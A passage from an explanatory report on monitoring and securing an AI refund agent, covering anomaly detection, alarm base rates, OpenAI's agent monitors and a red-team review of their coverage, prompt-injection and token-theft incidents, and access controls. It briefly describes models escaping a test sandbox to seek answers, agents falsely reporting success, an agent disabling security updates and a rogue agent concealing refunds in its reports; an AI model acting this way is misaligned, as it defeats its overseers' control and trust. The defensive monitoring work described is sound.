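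Shukla groups related measures into scores and gives each score $S_A$ a baseline $\theta_A$ that moves a little towards every new value:

$$\theta_A(t) = \lambda S_A(t) + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A(t-1)$$

The alarm sounds when the score $S_A(t)$ differs from its baseline $\theta_A(t)$ by more than $k$ times the score's rolling standard deviation. A larger $\lambda$ makes the baseline adapt faster, and Shukla's default is 0.25.

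An adaptive baseline can miss a gradual problem because it moves with the score. If a score rises by a constant amount $c$ each day, the gap between score and baseline settles at $c(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, or $3c$ when $\lambda$ is 0.25. Suppose the retailer applies the formula to the average refund, which rises by 10 cents a day. The gap never exceeds 30 cents, so no alarm sounds, yet after 100 days the average refund is $10 higher, which adds $2 million a month if there are 200,000 refunds a month. The retailer therefore also needs to compare current scores with those from a fixed earlier period, and to test statistically whether quality has fallen.

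### Unusual combinations

Two signals can look normal separately but abnormal together. Refunds and customer messages, for example, usually rise and fall together. If refunds are somewhat high in an hour when messages are somewhat low, the agent may be refunding customers twice.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is:

$$D^2(t) = (\mathbf{S}(t) - \boldsymbol{\mu}(t))^{\top}\, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}(t)^{-1}\, (\mathbf{S}(t) - \boldsymbol{\mu}(t))$$

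$\mathbf{S}$ is the list of current scores, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the list of their averages, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes how the scores vary together. For two signals with z-scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose hourly counts of refunds and messages have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average in one hour, the squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2$, is 2.4. If refunds are 1.5 above and messages 1.5 below in the next hour, $D^2$ is 45. For two normally distributed signals, $D^2$ exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time, so an alarm set at that level would go off in the second hour, even though neither signal would set one off alone.

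A 1% false-alarm rate applies to each check, so software that checks every minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day. The rate is only approximate for refunds, because a few very large payments can distort the distribution.

Shukla's full method combines moving baselines with this distance, using five scores that cover efficiency, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost. Shukla tested it on simulated records of agents modernizing software, checking data and drafting credit memos. Four kinds of problems were inserted into the records: agents straying from their goal, unsafe answers, bursts of negative feedback and jumps in cost. The results below are for straying agents, averaged over ten simulations.

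| Method | Average delay | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving baselines only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Combined method | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The combined method did best, but some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The table implies a saving of 6.7 seconds over fixed limits, while the text gives 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all types of trouble. The low false-positive rate also depends on the method's setting. When Shukla set it to catch 95% of anomalies, the rate was 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed limits.

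The paper's simulations give some support for combining the methods, but despite the "real-world" in its title, it offers hardly any evidence of how they would perform at a real company. Shukla describes 8,400 events from two weeks' use of an office assistant, in which two people marked the anomalies and largely agreed, but reports no separate results for these events. The paper also discusses three business deployments using public summaries, without running the monitor on any of them.

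### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Some alarms concern individual runs. Suppose 100 of the month's 200,000 runs are seriously harmful, for example because the agent pays a large refund to the wrong person. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 199,900 produces 90 true alarms and 1,999 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms are real.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models as monitors, defines the two error rates involved:

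$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the harmful runs that the detector catches and misses. $FP$ and $TN$ are the harmless runs that it flags and passes. Neither rate depends on how common harmful runs are, but the share of alarms that are real does. If $r$ is the share of harmful runs the detector catches, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $b$ the share of all runs that are harmful, then

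$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The effect of $b$ is easy to overlook when reading test results. *StepShield* (2026) tested a model judge that caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In its test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, a base rate the paper calls realistic. About 60% of the judge's alarms were therefore real, compared with 9% of the alarms from a detector that used fixed patterns. For the retailer, with 100 harmful runs in 200,000, the same judge would raise about 11,300 alarms a month, and fewer than 1% would be real.

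For half of its alarms to be real, the retailer's detector could flag no more than about one in 2,200 harmless runs. Few detectors are that accurate on their own, so companies usually have to change how they use them.

### Getting more out of each alarm

The retailer could put every alarm through a second check, which we assume confirms 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. Alternatively, it could run the detector only on refunds above $200. We assume there are 10,000 of these, including 60 of the 100 harmful runs.

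| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share real | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all runs | 90 | 1,999 | 4% | 10 |
| Second check on each alarm | 81 | 100 | 45% | 19 |
| Refunds above $200 only | 54 | 99 | 35% | 46 |
| Both changes | 49 | 5 | 91% | 51 |

Every increase in the share of alarms that are real means missing some cases. The second check looks like the better option here. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, it reduces the reviewers' work from 174 hours a month to 15. Even a slow, expensive check would be practical, because it handles only 2,089 runs.

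The calculation assumes, however, that the second check doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes. Two model judges with similar instructions may well misjudge the same runs, so combining different kinds of check is better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed. A small statistical classifier that flagged 10% of runs found 72% of these false successes, while the best model judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false. Each method caught some failures the other missed, and a weighted combination ranked runs better than the classifier alone.

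A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with *StepShield*, where the model judge did far better than fixed patterns. A rogue action is often visible in the record of the run, but a false success ends with a convincing claim of success, which a judge may believe. A retailer should test a detector on the specific failure it wants to catch.

Narrowing the scope of monitoring leads to fewer missed problems when the excluded material is irrelevant. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a tool that watches for changes in an agent's persona, was raising false alerts on automatic system notices because they contained suspicious-looking technical words. Skipping those notices cut false alerts by an estimated 80% in the developers' own sessions. If the retailer found a similar source of noise and removed 80% of its false alarms without missing any more real problems, 18% of the remaining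 alarms would be real.

A company can also set the detector's limit to suit its reviewers. If people have checked 5,000 runs and found them correct, the company can set the limit at the score that only 50 of them exceed. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, as long as new runs resemble the old ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested several ways of keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen level while a model worked through mathematics problems. Methods with a single calibrated limit caught fewer wrong answers than more complicated methods, but caught them earlier. For a refund, early detection may matter more, since an alarm after the payment call can't prevent the payment.

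### Severity levels

Severity levels don't make an alarm more likely to be true. They determine what happens next. Boston and colleagues adapted four levels from a US military safety standard:

- L1, catastrophic: the whole process is compromised, so automated processing halts and the matter goes to a person immediately.
- L2, critical: the result is materially wrong, and a person must review it before anyone relies on it.
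- L3, marginal: the result is usable but worse than it should be, and staff check a sample from time to time.
- L4, negligible: software handles the problem, or it waits.

They tried this on 220 runs of an agent system that examined synthetic accounting documents. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the severity rules sent only 243 to people. Of those 243, 220 came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. The researchers had planted an error in 100 of the runs, and the monitors' findings looked the same in runs with and without those errors.

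The agent system had known defects, including one that made it treat every document as an invoice. That defect accounted for most of the findings and obscured the rest. The experiment shows that rules can sort alarms with few resources, but not that the important errors reach a person. It also suggests that alarms should be grouped by cause, so that one defect produces one alarm with a count of its occurrences.

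The number of overpayments matters for the refund agent too. If severity depended only on the size of each one, every $18 overpayment would be L4, although together they cost $36,000 a month. Boston and colleagues' full method also considers how likely a failure is to recur and how widely it spreads, but their experiment used severity alone.

### Block, alert or review later

A check can run before an action, soon after it, or much later. The choice depends mainly on whether the company can undo the action.

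| Check | Suitable for | Refund example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block before the action | Irreversible or very costly actions | Payment to a bank account added today | An honest customer waits |
| Alert within minutes | Actions that can be undone for a limited time; harm that builds up | A surge in refunds before the nightly payout | An employee is interrupted |
| Review after days or weeks | Reversible or minor actions | A rude message, a wrong case category | Some reviewing time |

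How easily an action can be reversed can depend on the time of day. If the retailer sends payouts to the bank at midnight, it can cancel a refund at noon by changing a record, but the next morning it has to ask the customer for the money. An alert with a one-hour delay is therefore fast enough for most of the day but too slow for a refund issued at 11:30 p.m. A message that discloses someone's address is irreversible as soon as the agent sends it.

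If the retailer blocked every suspicious case, it would hold up about 2,000 harmless ones a month at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Blocking checks should therefore mostly be exact rules, such as refusing any refund above the price paid. They also have to be fast. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the classifier took about 1 millisecond per run and a call to a model judge took about 4 seconds. The coat refund took 8.4 seconds in total, so adding a judge before the payment would lengthen the customer's wait by almost half.

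The retailer can estimate how much a delayed alert would cost. The agent handles about 140 cases in 30 minutes, so if an update made every refund $18 too large, a half-hour delay would cost about $2,500.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI monitors agents it uses internally for coding and research. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor for agents that work for hours or days. The monitor reviews the whole run so far, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and may let it continue if the alarm was false.

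OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. OpenAI gives no percentages, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

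OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a larger system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine tool calls, available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by a human response.

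OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. A likely breach of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority, and the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system flags a concern. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The August post doesn't give the number of alerts or the false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell from it how many pauses are justified.

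OpenAI's monitoring coverage has grown from an earlier focus on the uses it considered riskiest, which left out some training and other model use that involved tools. The August rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For the stronger Astra model, they cover all use with tools.

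*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports a three-week outside test that found a number of weaknesses in the system as it stood by July 21, before these changes. Rein works at METR, which evaluates AI models. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) gives METR's estimates of coverage at that time. About 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For internal agents that reached strong models through a general programming interface, the figure was roughly 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty.

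Even a good detector misses harmful runs in traffic it doesn't cover. If monitoring caught 90% of harmful runs in the traffic it covered, and harmful runs were spread evenly, coverage of 75% to 94% would mean catching 68% to 85% of all harmful runs. A retailer that rents its model usually can't inspect the model's internal activity as OpenAI does, but it can still copy the approach of using checks that need little compute on every run and more demanding ones on the few that look suspicious.

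### Who receives the alarm and who may stop the agent

Many companies haven't settled who is responsible for monitoring. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) describes a Cisco survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. In it, 38% said their organization had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. Cisco sells monitoring software through its Splunk business, so it has an interest in such findings, but the problem is plausible because a wrong refund involves software, money and customer service at once.

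The retailer should give each type of alarm one owner and one deputy. The engineer on call can take outages and runaway costs, the payments team can take policy breaches and unusual totals, and the security team can take suspected attacks. The head of customer service can review repeat contacts and corrections weekly, since they don't need an immediate response. Each alarm should include the limit that was crossed and a link to the trace. If the owner doesn't respond within a set time, the alarm should go to the deputy.

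Anyone on call should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, but restarting it should require approval from the manager responsible for it. Stopping everything is often unnecessary, and the engineer might instead end one run, return to the previous version, or remove the agent's access to `issue_refund` while it continues to answer questions. The payment service should enforce that removal by refusing requests from the agent's account, so that the block works even if the agent's software is faulty. Someone must then check the ledger for payments that were under way when access was removed.

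OpenAI's rule of pausing unless people can clear the alarm is sensible for the most severe level, but it would be unworkable for all of the retailer's 2,089 monthly alarms, about 70 a day. A full stop also sends roughly 280 cases an hour to human staff. At five minutes a case, that takes 23 people, and if the retailer hasn't arranged for them, the engineer on call will hesitate to order a full stop.

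## How can attacks and misuse of access be limited and detected?

The $90 coat refund was an accident, but an attacker could try to cause wrong payments on purpose. The company's instructions, the customer's message and the results of tool calls all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the text it should follow from the rest. A misleading message can make a chatbot that only writes give a bad answer, but it may make the refund agent call a tool with whatever access the retailer has given it.

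An attack through hostile text succeeds only if the text reaches the model, the model acts on it and the software permits the action. Relying on the model alone is risky because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the model follows one hostile message in 1,000. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 5,000 messages succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99%. A payment service that checks each request against a fixed rule can refuse a forbidden payment however often the model requests it.

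### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Security specialists call it indirect when the instructions arrive in a source such as a document or web page rather than in the attacker's own conversation with the agent. For example, a customer might attach a repair shop's report containing a sentence that tells the agent to refund the whole order.

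Researchers have found such weaknesses in widely sold products. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes one in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building business agents. Researchers showed that anyone could type instructions into a public form for potential customers, and the agent might treat them as trusted and email out customer records. A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, could have sent customer data to an attacker through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product. Both companies patched the flaws. The article reports no actual thefts.

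A patch closes one route of attack, but other hostile texts can still mislead the model. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in its benchmark *FrontierBreach*. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers a review of 100 agents in commercial use, of which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed, so the figure may overstate the danger for a narrow refund agent. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

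### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with little access uses to do what they could not do directly. Suppose a customer gives the refund agent a stranger's order number and asks where the order was delivered. The customer has no right to see that order, but the agent can open every order. If the order database checks only the agent's permissions, it will return the stranger's address, even if the request contains no hidden instructions.

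An attack on Instagram in 2026 followed this pattern. Its owner, Meta, used an AI-assisted support tool to help people who were locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system failed to check whether the email address a person gave belonged to the account, so it sent password-reset links to strangers. Meta blamed a bug in separate code and wrote that the AI tool had "functioned as intended". This defence is narrow, but it correctly places the repair in that code, since a better-behaved model would not have replaced the missing check.

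Meta told officials in Maine that the attack may have affected 20,225 people, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. The number is an upper limit because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. The attackers could have reached contact details, dates of birth and private messages, though Meta did not know what, if anything, they had read. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers said the method failed on accounts that required a second login step.

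The abuse began on April 17 and Meta discovered it on May 31, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. By then, instructions were circulating on Telegram and hackers had defaced the Obama White House's account. Meta switched off the tool that day, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users prove their identity again. It promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems.

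Meta might have shortened those 44 days by setting an alarm for any reset link sent to an address not already on the account, since there should have been none. The retailer can do the same for refunds to cards that did not pay for the order.

### Stolen agent identity

An agent proves its identity to other software with a secret key or token. If someone steals a refund agent's token, they can call the payment service directly without having to mislead the model. The agent's instructions have no effect on those calls.

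Drift, an AI chat agent for sales supplied by Salesloft, held OAuth tokens, which are digital keys that let one online service into another without a password. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from Drift customers' Salesforce systems between August 8 and 18, 2025. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected, according to CyberScoop.

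The stolen data included support cases and records of accounts, users and sales opportunities, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). The attackers were looking for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. They also opened a small number of Google email accounts connected to Drift. *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, from the security vendor Wiz, reports that Google, Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled the tokens, Google disabled its connection to Drift, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Wiz also advised customers to replace the credentials of every other application connected to Drift.

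### Compromised third-party tools

A third-party tool is compromised when an attacker gains control of it or its supplier. For example, an attacker could take over the outside service that the retailer's agent uses to track parcels and make it report delivered parcels as lost. The agent would then refund goods that customers have received, and every span in the trace would look normal.

Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on agents in May 2026, available as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In their first example, which concerns a compromised tool, an organization has an agent that manages purchasing approvals and writes to suppliers. For convenience, the organization gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those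 permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually start relying on the purchasing agent's results.

An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because the agent's identity appears beside every action, so the organization is slow to notice.

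The log in this example is accurate, but it does not record who or what caused the approval. The organization would be more likely to notice the problem if it matched each payment with a record from a different system, such as an employee's purchase request. Similarly, the retailer can match every refund with a customer's claim, and every "lost parcel" refund with the courier's delivery record.

### Two lists of risks

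The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege: the agent has more access than it needs, or someone else can use its access, as in the purchasing example.
- Design and configuration: the weakness comes from how the company set up the system. In the agencies' example, a support agent relies on permission decisions saved when it started. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use account functions that should need a new check each time, and can move on to nearby agents that handle billing and refunds.
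- Behaviour: the agent does something its owner did not intend, with or without an attacker. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structure: problems spread through the links between agents and tools. One agent invents an answer, and the next treats it as fact.
- Accountability: nobody can establish which decision caused the result, for example because several agents contributed to a payment and their logs are in pieces.

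An incident can belong to several groups. The purchasing example involves too much access, a weak supplier and uninformative logs. The groups therefore work better as a checklist than as a way to count incidents.

OWASP, a nonprofit organization for software security, has a more detailed list of ten risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the 2026 edition in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The right-hand column applies them to the retailer.

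| OWASP risk | Possible case at the retailer |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Text in an attachment turns the agent from checking a claim to paying it |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate bulk-update tool to close hundreds of open claims |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | A thief issues refunds with the agent's token |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker takes over the parcel-tracking service |
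| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program that came with a customer's file |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a customer's rights stays in the agent's memory and affects later cases |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message tells the paying agent that the deciding agent has approved a claim |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One wrong stock record leads one agent to refund orders and another to reorder the goods |
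| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished but wrong summary persuades an employee to approve a refund |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent refunds everyone to reduce complaints and conceals this in its reports |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these risks are not theoretical and name a real incident for six of the ten. They name none for identity abuse, though the Drift thefts would fit. The announcement doesn't report how common each risk is, so the retailer should prioritize them by what its own agent can do. For instance, ASI05 is a minor concern for an agent that cannot run code.

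### Seven ways to limit access

**Inventory.** The retailer needs a list of its agents, with each one's owner, tools and credentials, so that it doesn't overlook any when restricting access. The six agencies recommend regularly comparing this list with the agents that are actually running, and refusing any agent or key that is not on it. The retailer can track how many agent identities appear in service logs but not on the list, which should be zero. A listed agent that has done nothing for a month probably has access that nobody needs.

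**Separate identities.** Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys and should not share an account with employees or other agents. If two agents share a key, the payment service cannot tell them apart, and cancelling the key stops both. Comparing the ledger with the audit log can reveal theft as well as missing records. If a refund carries the agent's identity but matches no run, someone may have issued it with a stolen key.

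Under **least privilege**, an agent has only the access its task needs. The refund agent needs to read the orders of the customer it is serving and request refunds on them, but it does not need to export the customer database or change prices. This also limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, which would open one customer's orders rather than everyone's. The retailer can check which permissions the agent has not used in the past 90 days and consider removing them. It should also count refused requests, since a sudden rise may mean that somebody is testing what the agent can access.

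**Short-lived credentials.** A token that expires soon is of little use to a thief. The coat refund took 8.4 seconds, so a payment token could expire after five minutes. If a run has to wait for a person's approval, the software can issue a new token once approval is given. In the Drift case, however, ThaiCERT reports that the thieves also sought refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens. The retailer should therefore keep the credentials for renewing tokens in a separate service that the agent cannot read. To detect misuse, the retailer can monitor the age of each token at use, attempts to use expired tokens, and renewals that match no open case.

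**A policy check at each tool call.** The six agencies want a central service to check identity and permission at every request, because a permission that was right at start-up may be wrong an hour later. For a refund, the check could be:

$$\text{allow} \iff (u = o) \wedge (a \le p - q) \wedge (d = d_0) \wedge (H + a \le C)$$

Here $u$ is the logged-in customer and $o$ is the customer who placed the order. The amount requested is $a$, the price paid for the items in the claim is $p$, and the amount already refunded on those items is $q$. The refund would go to $d$, and the original means of payment is $d_0$. The agent has refunded a total of $H$ in the past hour, and the hourly limit is $C$.

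The agent proposes the order, the amount and the destination. The checking program must get all the other values from the login system, the order database and the ledger, because an attacker may have influenced anything the agent reports. For the coat, $a$ is $90 but $p - q$ is $72, so the program refuses the payment. The original check compared $a$ with the order total and allowed the payment.

If two requests for the same coat arrive together, $q$ may still be zero when each is checked, and the customer gets $144. The payment service should therefore check and record each refund in a single step. The retailer can detect requests that bypass the check by counting the payments in the ledger that have no matching "allow" decision.

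**Isolation.** The refund agent should run where it can reach only the few services it needs. The six agencies also suggest giving agents separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts. The retailer could have one agent read attachments and send a second agent, which can request payments, only a few fixed fields such as the type of damage and the date. Because the date field holds only a date, it cannot pass on a hidden instruction, although the date itself may be false.

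Isolation can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models, with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, escaped their test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in other software. They then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the test's answers. A refund agent is unlikely to attempt this, but companies have reason not to rely on isolation alone.

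The telemetry here is the list of blocked connections. An empty list could mean that no forbidden connections were attempted, or that the blocking or logging has failed. A scheduled program should therefore attempt a forbidden connection every day and confirm that it fails and appears in the log.

**Limits on amounts and destinations** reduce the damage when everything else has failed. At an average of $80 a refund, the agent pays out about $22,000 an hour. If the busiest normal hour reaches $50,000, the retailer might set the hourly limit $C$ at $60,000. Suppose the price check then breaks and an attacker issues a $500 refund every second. In half an hour, the attacker would get $900,000 without the hourly limit, but at most $60,000 with it.

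The limit should always apply to the total from the past 60 minutes. If the total were reset on the hour, an attacker could take $60,000 just before two o'clock and another $60,000 just after. One drawback of the limit is that an attacker could use it up on purpose and leave honest customers waiting.

A limit on destinations is even more useful for refunds. If money can go only to the card used for the purchase, most outsiders have nothing to gain from misleading the agent. A person can handle refunds that must go elsewhere because the customer's account is closed. The retailer should watch for payments to any destination other than the original card, hours when refunds come close to the hourly limit, and clusters of refunds just below a threshold, which can be a sign that someone has worked out the threshold.

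None of these measures stops a customer who lies about a torn seam on a coat they did buy, because the refund would be within every limit. The retailer has to look for that kind of fraud in patterns of claims, as shops did before they had agents.

### Fixed rules and model-based filters

A fixed rule, such as comparing the refund with the price paid, is fast and works even if an attacker knows it. But it only covers what the retailer can express as a rule, and attackers can try to mislead an agent with too many different messages for rules to cover them all.

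A model-based filter reads text and estimates whether it contains an attack. It can recognize wording that nobody anticipated, but it can also make mistakes. Because the filter is itself a model, the hostile text it reads may mislead it too.

The six agencies recommend using both rules and filters, together with a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. They write that controls on what an agent reads can "partially mitigate" common risks, but they give no measurements comparing rules with filters.

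Suppose 1,000 hostile messages arrive in a month, the filter misses 5% of them, and the agent would obey 2%. The filter then lets 50 messages through. If the two weaknesses were unrelated, the agent would obey about one of those 50. But the messages that fool the filter may also be the ones that fool the agent, especially if both use similar models. In the worst case, all 20 messages that the agent would obey are among the 50 that get through. A supplier's figure for its filter alone is therefore weak evidence of how safe the whole system is.

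Fixed rules should still determine whether a payment may go ahead, but the filter can be used to set how much access a run gets. If the filter flags a message, the software can withdraw `issue_refund` for the rest of that run and pass the case to an employee. This follows the agencies' advice to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. It also makes false alarms less harmful, since an honest customer waits longer but still gets the refund. The retailer should log data about the filter, including its version, its score for each message and the employee's verdict on each flagged case. It should also send the filter known test attacks every week, because verdicts on flagged cases provide no information about the attacks the filter missed.

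### Should agents do sensitive work at all?

The most disputed advice in the joint guidance is that organizations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, it rules out the refund agent, which handles home addresses and purchase histories and pays out money.

The six agencies urge caution because security tools and standards for agents are immature, agents can behave in ways their developers did not foresee, and rules written for human employees do not always suit software. They also consider current tests so incomplete that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible. Until that changes, they recommend putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

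Many companies have already gone further than this. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies are connecting customer-service agents directly to internal systems and letting them issue refunds and change account details. Tech Times describes companies giving agents access to email and internal documents. The agencies write that agents "often" handle a significant amount of sensitive information. None of these sources gives the number of companies doing this, and a common practice is not necessarily safe. The 700 organizations in the Drift case had also connected an agent to their customer records.

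The guidance is also less strict in its details than in that one sentence. It calls for human approval of high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never allowed to take them. It advises companies to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but sets no threshold for "low-risk". In July, the Australian Signals Directorate separately gave milder advice, telling organizations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's access, which supports a staged rollout rather than a permanent ban on higher-risk uses.

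The agencies' advice is more persuasive for personal data than for money. A cap on refunds limits the retailer's hourly loss to a known amount, but the retailer cannot take back a disclosed address. The retailer could therefore reasonably let the agent issue small refunds to the original card, but follow the advice almost literally on personal data by letting the agent see only one customer's orders at a time, with no card numbers and no way to search for anyone else.

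## How is an agent's risk reviewed, and when must a person approve its actions?

In a risk review, the company decides whether to let the agent pay small refunds by itself. One condition it can set is an approval point, where the agent must wait for a person's consent.

### The steps of a review

A review starts with the agent's purpose and owner. The purpose should be specific enough to show which tasks fall outside it. For example, "refunds for damaged, late or missing goods" excludes goodwill payments, but "helping customers" is too broad to set a limit. The owner is a named manager who is responsible for the agent's results. Someone else should lead the review, because the owner usually wants the agent to launch.

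The reviewers then list what the agent can read and do. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, its tools, and the environment it runs in. Anthropic says attackers can exploit even a well-trained model if the other parts are badly set up. Reviewers who looked only at the refund agent's model and instructions would miss that the payment service compared each refund with the order total instead of the price paid.

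Once the reviewers have the map, they can ask what would happen if the agent used each tool wrongly once, wrongly ten thousand times, or on an attacker's behalf. For each harm, they record whether anyone can undo it and, if so, by what deadline.

The review should list each control with the harm it limits and the system that enforces it. A sentence in the agent's instructions is a weak control because the model may not follow it. The test evidence should cover the controls as well as the agent. For example, a tester can send a $90 refund request directly to the payment service for a coat that cost $72, and confirm that the service rejects it.

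OpenAI wants to work towards safety cases for its own training of advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Other safety-critical industries already use them. A refund agent doesn't need such a long document, but the retailer can still list the evidence beside each claim. For example, the claim "The agent cannot refund more than the customer paid" needs evidence about the payment service, because a good test score for the agent doesn't establish it.

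Remaining risk is what can still go wrong once the controls are in place. Suppose a fault makes the agent overpay all night and nobody answers the alarm for eight hours. With an hourly limit of $60,000, the agent could still pay out $480,000. Few customers write at night, so the retailer could set a night limit of $15,000 an hour, which would reduce the worst case to $120,000.

The review ends with a decision, its conditions and an expiry date. Each condition must be something a person or a program can check, such as "withdraw `issue_refund` if the price check fails its daily test" rather than "monitor closely".

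A compact review of the refund agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Refunds for damaged, late or missing goods; head of customer service |
| Data and tools | One customer's orders at a time; `get_order`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund`; no card numbers, no customer search |
| Possible harms | Overpayment, wrong refusal, payment to a thief, disclosure of an address |
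| Reversibility | Refund: until the midnight payout. Refusal: if the customer complains. Disclosure: never |
| Controls | Payment service checks customer, price paid, card and hourly total; order database returns only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Test evidence | 400 cases, five runs each: 388 correct every time, 12 failures, all on exchanged goods. Payment service refused all 50 forbidden test payments |
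| Remaining risk | False claims of damage; some wrong refusals; up to $120,000 in one unattended night |
| Decision | Approved with conditions by the heads of finance and security |
| Conditions | Original card only; a person approves refunds above $200 and all claims on exchanged goods; night limit of $15,000 an hour |
| Expiry date | Six months after launch |

The agent got 97% of the test cases right every time. All the failures involved exchanged goods, so the reviewers send claims involving exchanged goods to a person.

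### When to review again

A one-time sign-off covers the agent as it was on the day of signing. Suppose in the following year the supplier replaces the model three times, the retailer edits the instructions every two weeks, and four tools change. After those 33 changes, the signed document no longer describes the agent in use. The purchasing agent in the six cyber agencies' example had this problem because its owner reviewed permissions only at launch.

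Thirty-three full reviews a year would be too many, so the effort should depend on the change. For a reworded greeting, the retailer need only rerun the tests and log the result. For a new model, tool or refund rule, it should run the full set of tests and recheck the affected rows of the review. Before any increase in access, such as a higher limit or a new kind of customer data, it should repeat the whole review.

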